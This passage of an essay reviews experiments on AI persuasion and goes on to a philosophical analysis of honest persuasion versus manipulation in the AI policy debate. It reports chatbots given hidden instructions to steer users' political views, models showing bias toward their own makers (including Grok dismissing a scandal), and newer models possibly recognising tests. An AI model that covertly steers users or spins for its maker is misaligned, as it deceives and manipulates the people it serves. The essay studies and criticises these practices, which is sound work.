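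Most of the change in opinion disappeared. Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### Eight weeks of hidden steering

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. A company that wanted to influence its users might instead slip arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service to test how well this works (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

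The researchers recruited registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group kept the normal chatbot for eight weeks. Another got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was meant to add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when a related topic such as jobs or taxes came up. The third group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

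Velez and colleagues chose this policy partly because few people have firm opinions about it and partly because it is closely associated with AI developers, so a company might want to promote it.

The hidden arguments changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could easily be zero. The open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

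Users who received the hidden steering were slightly more likely to call the service biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. People didn't much like the open persuader either. They rated it as far more biased than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but they still moved towards its position.

### Openness or a larger dose?

It would be convenient for advocates of honesty if this showed that open persuasion beats hidden persuasion. But the open chatbot also delivered much more argument. Despite changes to the service that created more openings, 40% of the people in the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. To estimate the effect on those who did hear the intended argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people it had reached, which was 51%:

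effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of 0.36. But a typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, one hidden argument would have an effect of 0.36 × 54 ÷ 212, or about 0.09, which is close to what the researchers found. This rule is crude, and people reached by the hidden arguments usually heard more than one, but the amount of argument could account for most of the gap.

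Timing probably accounts for some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the hidden group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier. The estimated effect on those reached was twice as large, at 0.14, among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours. These people weren't randomly selected, so they may have differed in other ways. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted.

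People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the overall effect was so small that the study would probably have missed a difference even if each extra argument had shifted opinions as much as the others.

An earlier trial on the same service gives the best evidence that hiding the aim doesn't make persuasion weak. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and to be balanced with the other half. The hidden advocacy moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the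 topics differed. Still, a hidden persuader seems to be fairly effective once people are talking about its topic.

A persuader can also be open about a subject without disclosing the motive for raising it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and this helped protect them from being persuaded. Someone who discloses the aim may therefore lose some influence, as health authorities did when they were candid about a vaccine's drawbacks. But even if disclosure removed three-quarters of a 21-point effect, about five points would remain, still far more than one. An honest persuader who gets a proper conversation could therefore do much better than a dishonest one who gets only a passing remark.

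Getting people to have that conversation is the hard part. Everyone in the third group had one because the researchers paid them to. If only one user in twenty agreed to discuss basic income, and their views moved by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about one point, the same as the hidden steering achieved. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 6% of American conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026. People who choose to discuss politics also tend to have firmer views than people who are paid to.

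To separate the effect of openness from that of the argument's length, an experiment would need to vary the two independently. Some people would get a long argument and others a brief one, and half of each group would learn in advance what the chatbot was meant to persuade them of. The present comparison changes length, timing and openness all at once.

### When the subject is AI

No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot argue about the risks of AI, how governments should regulate it or whether anyone should build self-improving AI. This is a serious gap, because people might react differently when an AI is talking about AI. A fluent, helpful chatbot that warns about superintelligence might make the danger seem more real, or its helpfulness might make the warning hard to believe.

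The nearest substitute is an experiment by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models, which had no instructions to persuade. Half the topics came from Meta's 2023 deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling that person. Among people who discussed these topics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

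On average, opinions shifted in similar directions to those in the deliberative poll. People who talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern. A ten-minute chat reproduced some of the effect of a much longer exercise, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that chatbots can educate people cheaply. Unlike the deliberative polls, though, the chats didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas other citizens are more willing to disagree.

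The proposals were also fairly harmless to the companies. A chatbot that is fair about a rule on citing sources, which might annoy its developer, might not be fair about a halt to self-improving AI, which would end the developer's main project.

### Can an AI company's product be a fair teacher?

Several companies' models are already lenient towards their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as how the story reflected on the firm. They tested whether each company's models were more lenient towards it than towards other companies, and adjusted for how other companies' models treated the same stories, since some firms' scandals may be less serious.

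A score of 1 would mean that models were always entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most lopsided answers, a user showed xAI's Grok a report that the model had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When the user asked how they should change their dealings with xAI, Grok replied, "No changes needed."

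The study can't show whether the bias is deliberate. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or the model might pick up the habit from employees' writing or in some other way. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least biased. That may be real progress, but newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

A score of 0.04 is small, and many human teachers are probably more biased in favour of their employers. But the researchers needed hundreds of answers per model to measure this bias, so a single user would not notice it, and a chatbot repeats it to millions of people.

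Asking a rival company's chatbot would help with this kind of loyalty, but not with a bias that all the companies' models share. Finke and Casper compared companies with each other, so their method would miss a general tilt towards AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for one by comparing AI with other subjects. When asked for open-ended advice on what to study or invest in, models usually mention AI and, when they do, usually put it first. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The models may have picked up this bias from the internet instead of from their makers, but that doesn't change the advice users get.

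These biases concern scandals and careers, so they aren't evidence of how a chatbot would handle an argument about extinction. The direction of any bias there is hard to guess. A company may want to reassure people, but one that markets itself as the careful developer could benefit from public alarm.

A chatbot can still be a good teacher of much of the subject. It can explain how AI research works, set out each side's best case and answer follow-up questions, which a leaflet can't. It is least suited to advising people on whether to let its own maker build self-improving AI. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train models to disclose such conflicts of interest, and some Claude models occasionally do so already. Users who see a disclosure know to be careful, but they still can't see what the chatbot has left out. To find those omissions, outsiders would have to regularly ask every company's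 models the same questions about AI and have both supporters and opponents of a halt mark the answers.

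## When persuasion is honest and when it is manipulation

Most people would object to a chatbot that secretly argued for its maker's favourite policy, even if all its claims were true and hardly anyone changed their mind. Explaining why is harder, as is deciding whether the same objection applies to a campaigner who starts by talking about jobs or a company that runs an emotional commercial. Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

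### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

On one view, manipulation bypasses people's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, because viewers would buy a Coke without noticing the message that made them want it. Hardly any real method works like that, so some philosophers use a looser version. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily detect. But many people would call a teenager manipulative for nagging his parents for a phone, even though he hides nothing.

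Defining manipulation as any influence other than rational argument is too broad. It would cover nagging, but it would also cover a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, which doesn't seem manipulative even if it frightens smokers who already know the facts.

On the trickery account, manipulators get people to believe, feel or notice the wrong things. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago plants a handkerchief to make Othello suspect his wife. Robert Noggle's version of this account suits the AI debate well because it covers more than lies. Noggle argues that people can also go wrong by feeling an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or by focusing on something that matters less to their choice. A campaigner could therefore trick an audience using only true statements. However, a man who says he'll never speak to his sister again unless she lends him money is manipulating her,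 even though he may not be tricking her about anything.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulators must know that the reasons they offer are bad. Claudia Mills thinks they must, while others think it is enough that the reasons are bad. A campaigner who sincerely overstates the danger of AI is only mistaken on Mills's view, but a manipulator on the others' view. Mills's view seems better for deciding whether to blame the speaker, though a sincere overstatement misinforms the audience just as much as a knowing one.

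The pressure account covers the brother's case. Its standard example is a doctor who makes clear that he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms, without being convinced or forced. The account doesn't cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. It can also be too broad, since workers who openly threaten to strike are putting pressure on their employer, but few people would call them manipulative.

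Joining the accounts of manipulation with "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. For judging campaigns, it is enough to follow Anne Barnhill's suggestion and find the feature of a method that makes people complain about it, then ask whether that feature is really a problem.

Campaigners often defend framing by saying that nobody can avoid it. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have one described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the counterexample of a man on a packed train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a campaigner who has to choose some frame isn't entitled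 to choose one because it misleads people. The surgeon can give both numbers, and someone quoting an economic forecast can mention both the growth and the unemployment.

### How emotion and character can serve the truth

Aristotle disagreed with people who think an honest speaker should use nothing but argument. In *Rhetoric*, he wrote that people have "a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually find it. He thought that true and just causes tend to win when both sides speak equally well, so honest people who lose for lack of skill have themselves to blame.

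Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: the speaker's character, the listener's emotional state and the argument itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle's Rhetoric*). Each can help people judge well. An engineer's record of admitting mistakes is evidence that she'll be honest about her current project. Fear can help too, because someone who believes there is a one-in-four chance of extinction and feels nothing probably hasn't taken it in.

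Aristotle also thought it wrong to stir up jurors' anger or pity to distort their verdict, and compared this to bending a ruler before using it. So an appeal to emotion is legitimate if the emotion fits the facts and bears on the decision. The engineer can legitimately talk about her father's death if she has good reason to think that AI could cure cancer, but not if she uses the audience's sympathy to make a question about safety seem heartless.

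His confidence in the truth suits a courtroom better than the AI debate. Jurors hear both sides and judge events they can picture, but most people hear about superintelligence in fragments, often from only one side.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished speakers who seek agreement from speakers who seek an effect. Those who seek agreement let listeners challenge what they say as untrue, unjustified or insincere, and undertake to answer. Those who seek an effect use whatever will bring it about. They may do this openly, by bargaining or threatening, or secretly, while pretending to seek agreement. Habermas called this pretence manipulation when it is deliberate.

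A chatbot that drafts a dozen replies and sends the one most likely to shift opinion is troubling even when the reply is accurate. Part of the problem is that it selects replies only by their effect, so a good reason has no advantage over a bad one that is equally persuasive.

Even the most candid campaigner wants to influence people. But she may want them to agree because of her reasons, or she may not care why they agree. The difference shows when she discovers that many supporters signed her petition because they misunderstood it. If she wants them to agree because of her reasons, she'll correct them, even if some withdraw.

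### The argument for strategic speech

Many campaigners would accept all this and still say that they can't afford such scruples. Schneider felt a version of this conflict over climate change, and the defenders of the "dark arts" on LessWrong came close to stating it as an argument:

1. The stakes are extremely high. The decision about self-improving AI could determine whether humanity survives, or whether millions of people die of diseases that AI could have cured.
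2. Candour persuades fewer people than strategic speech, meaning speech chosen for its effect even if it misleads.
3. When the stakes are this high, people may use whatever persuades, and perhaps they must.

Sceptics deny the first premise because they expect AI to be an ordinary technology. Even if that premise is true, the argument also needs the premise that the campaigner is right. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, a campaigner who misleads the public into the wrong decision does a thousand times more harm.

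Campaigners for a halt can reply that the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. A country can end an unnecessary delay, but nobody can undo extinction, so even a modest chance of extinction might justify a halt. Developers can answer that the deaths of people who die of a curable disease during the delay can't be undone either. Whichever side is right, both can make their case openly. They disagree about which policy to choose, and that doesn't show that anyone needs to mislead the public.

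The second premise is partly true. The one-sided text about nuclear power won more support than the balanced one, and unanswered objections tend to weaken an argument. But speakers lose little trust by giving a numerical range, and answering objections tends to help. The premise is most plausible when a speaker knows of a serious objection and can't answer it, which is also when the audience most needs to hear the objection.

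Defenders of the third premise can cite emergencies. Suppose a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city and an interrogator can find it only by manipulating her. Almost everyone thinks he may do so. The case refutes the view that manipulation is always wrong all things considered, and many philosophers conclude that there is a moral reason against manipulation, which stronger reasons can sometimes outweigh.

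The interrogator knows there is a bomb, has no honest alternative, and is manipulating someone who is trying to commit murder. Campaigners, by contrast, are making a disputed forecast to people who have done nothing wrong, and they can still try candour. If an honest method would work nearly as well, they should use it, even on the view that manipulation is sometimes justified.

Manipulation also undermines the public consent that campaigners want. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent doesn't count if the doctor obtained it by manipulation. If a company gets the public to accept self-improving AI by hiding the risk, the public has acquiesced without giving permission. A halt based on a false story about jobs has a similar defect, and voters who discover the truth will have good reason to reverse it.

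The stronger conclusion, that campaigners *must* use whatever works, also justifies too much. If humanity's survival requires misleading voters, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also require forging their ballots. A defender could reply that forgers would get caught and damage the cause. But misleading voters may carry the same risk, so the defender would have to show that the deception is likely to stay hidden.

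### Weapons that work for either side

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander objected that effective but misleading methods can work for either side. He called violence a symmetric weapon because bad people can punch as hard as good people, and he thought the same about rhetoric and documentaries. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons can therefore hope only "to win by coincidence". Alexander considered reasoned debate asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because people who are right can find better evidence.

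Both sides of the AI dispute can use the same argument for strategic speech with equal sincerity. They want opposite policies, so at least one side would be using it to push the public towards a mistake. If both are equally good at misleading people, their efforts may cancel out and leave everyone worse informed. If they aren't, the richer or more skilful side will tend to win, though neither money nor skill is evidence that it is right.

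A simple calculation shows why candour can be the better choice even if it persuades fewer people. Suppose a campaigner has a 60% chance of being right. The right policy would do 100 units of good and the wrong one 100 units of harm. Strategic speech makes her policy three percentage points more likely whether she is right or wrong. Candour makes it two points more likely if she is right but only half a point if she is wrong, because listeners can spot some of her mistakes. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected benefits are:

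candour = (60% × 2) − (40% × 0.5) = 1.0

strategic speech = (60% × 3) − (40% × 3) = 0.6

With these numbers, strategic speech is the better choice only if her chance of being right is above about 71%. Many campaigners would claim to be surer than that, but high confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. People on the other side feel just as sure, and the sceptics and worried experts who debated for eight weeks still disagreed widely at the end.

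The calculation also assumes that people judge true arguments to be better than false ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. Chatbots' inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as their accurate ones, but a rule against false claims made it much harder for a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories.

Alexander later described an exception in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). He argued that debate can lead people away from the truth if the easy arguments favour one side and the hard ones favour the other. For example, he thinks the United States should pay members of Congress far more, because slightly better decisions would easily cover the cost, but he'd expect to lose a quick public argument to anyone who mentioned poor single mothers. People disagree about whether AI is such a subject. A person who hears one short argument and one short objection may end up further from the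 truth, whichever side is right.

He also thought people should use symmetric weapons, because their opponents will, but shouldn't mistake them for a long-term solution. That is reasonable advice about films and slogans, but it doesn't justify deception. If an opponent lies, that is a reason to expose the lies rather than mislead the same voters again.

### Could the method survive disclosure?

Immanuel Kant proposed a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that people can apply without knowing which side is right. He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle someone acts on. A campaigner fails this test if telling her audience how and why she is trying to persuade them would defeat her purpose.

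A campaigner who starts with jobs because they're easier to picture than superintelligence is being honest and could readily tell listeners the reason, but it is manipulation to talk about jobs so that people won't find out what their signature is for.

To apply the test, campaigners have to describe their principles specifically enough to include the part that the audience might object to. If they could be as general as they liked, anything would pass, because nobody would object to "We do what's best for humanity". They don't have to disclose every detail, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the government announced the date. The raid isn't unjust, and the public could accept a general rule that police may keep such dates secret.

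Passing the publicity test also doesn't make a method right, because the test is good at finding trickery but poor at finding pressure. A tyrant strong enough to crush any rebellion can safely announce that he'll execute rebels. Similarly, a super PAC can tell politicians that it will spend millions against anyone who regulates AI, and the threat works better the more of them hear it.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the idea behind the test. He thought an act could be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly, because other people would copy it badly. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. More recently, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued against the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching to everyone, and *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) defends the requirement against them.

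Sidgwick's view would justify the strategic campaigner's method only if she could keep it secret. Secrecy is hard to keep because campaigns depend on staff, donors and volunteers, and campaigners who test messages about AI have already published their advice online. A method that works only in secret is therefore a poor choice for them, even on Sidgwick's view.

When researchers warned people that a chatbot might try to influence them, the warning gave them some protection. A method of persuasion may still be honest if a warning weakens it a little, but it is manipulation if it depends on people not knowing about it.

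### The case against full openness

The strongest defence of keeping some things from the public is about science. Stephen John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) argues that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest, and that insisting on these virtues can be dangerous.

According to Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John thinks people rely on two assumptions when they learn from experts. The first is that scientific institutions are working properly, so scientists' claims meet scientific standards. The second is that claims which meet those standards deserve belief. People who reject climate science mostly doubt the first assumption.

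He then argues that many people have a false picture of science. For instance, they may think that good scientists are never dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. If people judge scientists by this picture, seeing more of how scientists work can make them distrust institutions that are working well.

This seems to have happened in 2009, when climate scientists' emails became public shortly before an international summit. One scientist had written of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The emails looked terrible, but on closer inspection they showed nothing like fraud, according to Moore's *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018).

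John argues against strict honesty with the example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep. The villagers will come only if he shouts that there is a pack. If he does, he has said something false, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading, and thinks climate scientists might similarly give a falsely precise estimate if an honest range would leave people doing nothing.

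Figdor replies that the shepherd is being paternalistic. John himself condemns "wishful speaking", which means presenting poorly established claims to achieve a practical goal, because it treats the audience's beliefs as mere tools. Figdor thinks well-leading does the same. She is right that the shepherd uses the villagers' beliefs as a tool, although John can reply that the villagers end up closer to the truth about the main issue. But they also end up with a false belief about the number of wolves, which could matter if they have to decide how many people should stay to guard the children.

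Moore adds that well-leading can't work if the speaker admits to it, so it fails the publicity test. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker, and is no help in winning over those who don't. He thinks John overlooks those who check experts on the public's behalf, such as journalists, parliamentary inquiries and randomly chosen citizens. Most voters couldn't interpret the climate scientists' emails, but they could learn what an inquiry had concluded. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as a form of paternalism.

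John has shown that releasing more information doesn't always leave people better informed. An AI company that published thousands of raw test results could confuse or frighten people without helping them. It would do better to explain the results or let outside experts study them. This is a reason to choose and explain information carefully, but it doesn't justify saying false things.

John's defence of well-leading also gives little help to either side of the AI dispute. It applies to claims that experts have established, and they have not established that superintelligence would kill everyone or that self-improving AI would cure most diseases in a few years. A campaigner who presents either as settled in order to change a law engages in wishful speaking, which John condemns. AI companies also lack the trust that well-leading requires.

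### Choosing what to teach

Education has these problems too, even though a teacher isn't supposed to persuade anyone. A teacher with one lesson on AI has to leave nearly everything out, and her selection will affect what the class thinks. Even a nutrition label on a packet of biscuits makes shoppers think about health instead of taste. People drastically lowered their estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction after seeing an accurate list of rare events and their odds, so the choice of background facts can matter more than any argument.

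Teachers also influence people by deciding which questions to treat as sensible, which experts to take seriously and when to end a discussion. These choices are not manipulation in themselves, and a teacher who refused to make them would only leave them to the textbook's author.

A teacher is educating her students if she gives them the means to disagree with her. She includes the objections that the other side considers strongest, rather than the ones she finds easiest to answer. She explains how she chose the material and where to find what she left out. If a developer teaches a class about self-improving AI and a student ends up opposing it for good reasons, he should be able to count that as a success. If he would see it as a failure of communication, he is campaigning, which is legitimate as long as he doesn't call it a lesson.

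Alexander makes a related complaint that public debate is like a classroom in which everyone thinks they are the teacher, and one of them responds to terrible test results by planning a more engaging curriculum. Both camps in the AI dispute tend to ask how to get their message across, and less often ask what would show them that they were wrong. Anyone who can't answer the second question is badly placed to teach the subject.

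### Five examples

The tests give different results for methods that people are using, or could easily use, in the AI dispute. The table's last column shows whether each method could still work if the audience knew about it.

| Method | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Survives disclosure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out counterarguments | Partly | If listeners expect a full account | No | Usually, in open advocacy |
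| Opening with jobs when one fears extinction | Only until the speaker mentions extinction | If jobs are a pretext | No | Yes, unless they are a pretext |
| An AI-funded advertisement about immigration | Yes, the purpose | Perhaps not about the candidate | Not on viewers | Doubtful |
| An emotional company commercial | Partly | If the emotion doesn't fit the facts | No | Usually |
| A covertly steering chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | No |

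**Leaving out counterarguments** is acceptable when the audience knows it is hearing one side and can easily hear the other. Readers don't expect a campaign leaflet to contain the opposition's case. It becomes manipulation when people rely on the speaker for a full account, or when she leaves out something she believes could reasonably change their decision and that they are unlikely to hear elsewhere. By this standard, the engineer who conceals her one-in-twenty estimate of disaster from a town meeting is manipulating the voters, and Leahy and Alfour would call it lying.

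A speaker who fears that AI will cause human extinction can honestly open with job losses if she really worries about them too and mentions extinction before asking for a decision. The political theorist Keith Dowding offers the useful rule that people shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A campaigner who thinks job losses are trivial breaks this rule by opening with them, even if every figure she quotes is correct. The rule is too strict in some cases. An atheist can honestly tell a Christian audience what follows from the Bible, as long as she makes clear that she is arguing from their beliefs and not her own.

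The tests for manipulation give the most different results for an AI-funded advertisement about immigration. Its claims may be true and relevant to the election, so viewers may learn something useful about the candidate. But they are unlikely to guess that the sponsor's purpose is to influence AI policy. Radim Belohrad treats this gap between real and apparent motives as the defining feature of manipulation.

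The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by "structuring the world" instead of changing minds. He would have described the advertisement that way, because it is meant to change who sits in Congress. On balance the advertisement is manipulative, but its sponsors could fix most of the problem by stating on screen that AI investors paid for it and whether they want looser or stricter AI laws. If they would expect the advertisement to backfire with that disclosure, this suggests how much it relied on viewers not knowing.

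**An emotional company commercial** may contain the least argument of the five, but it is usually the least worrying because viewers know the company is trying to make them like it. Some philosophers think such advertising manipulates people by linking a product to feelings it doesn't warrant, as cigarette advertisements did by associating smoking with a vigorous cowboy. Robert Arrington argued that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone.

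Aristotle compared swaying a judge through emotion to bending a ruler before using it, and the comparison helps to separate honest persuasion from manipulation. A company whose AI is helping to develop a treatment appeals to a fitting emotion when it shows hopeful patients, provided it doesn't suggest that the cure already exists. If it uses the same patients to make people feel that regulating AI would be cruel, it distorts the judgment they need to assess regulation.

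**A covertly steering chatbot** is the clearest case of manipulation. Users think they are getting help with their own question, while the company is using the answer to push a policy. Disclosure would defeat the method, which works partly because users aren't on guard. The hidden arguments about basic income hardly moved anyone, which makes such a chatbot less harmful but no less manipulative. It passes only the pressure test, so passing a single test is weak evidence that persuasion is honest.

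It is harder to say whether a chatbot is manipulating users when it favours its maker without anyone at the company having told it to. Many philosophers think manipulation requires some kind of intention, in which case the chatbot is only biased. Michael Klenk argues instead that people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether the method reveals good reasons. On his view, a company can manipulate users through neglect if it trains a chatbot to win their approval and never checks whether it is also winning them over to the company's interests. Users get the same slanted answer whether or not the company intended it, so the company has a duty to look for the bias.
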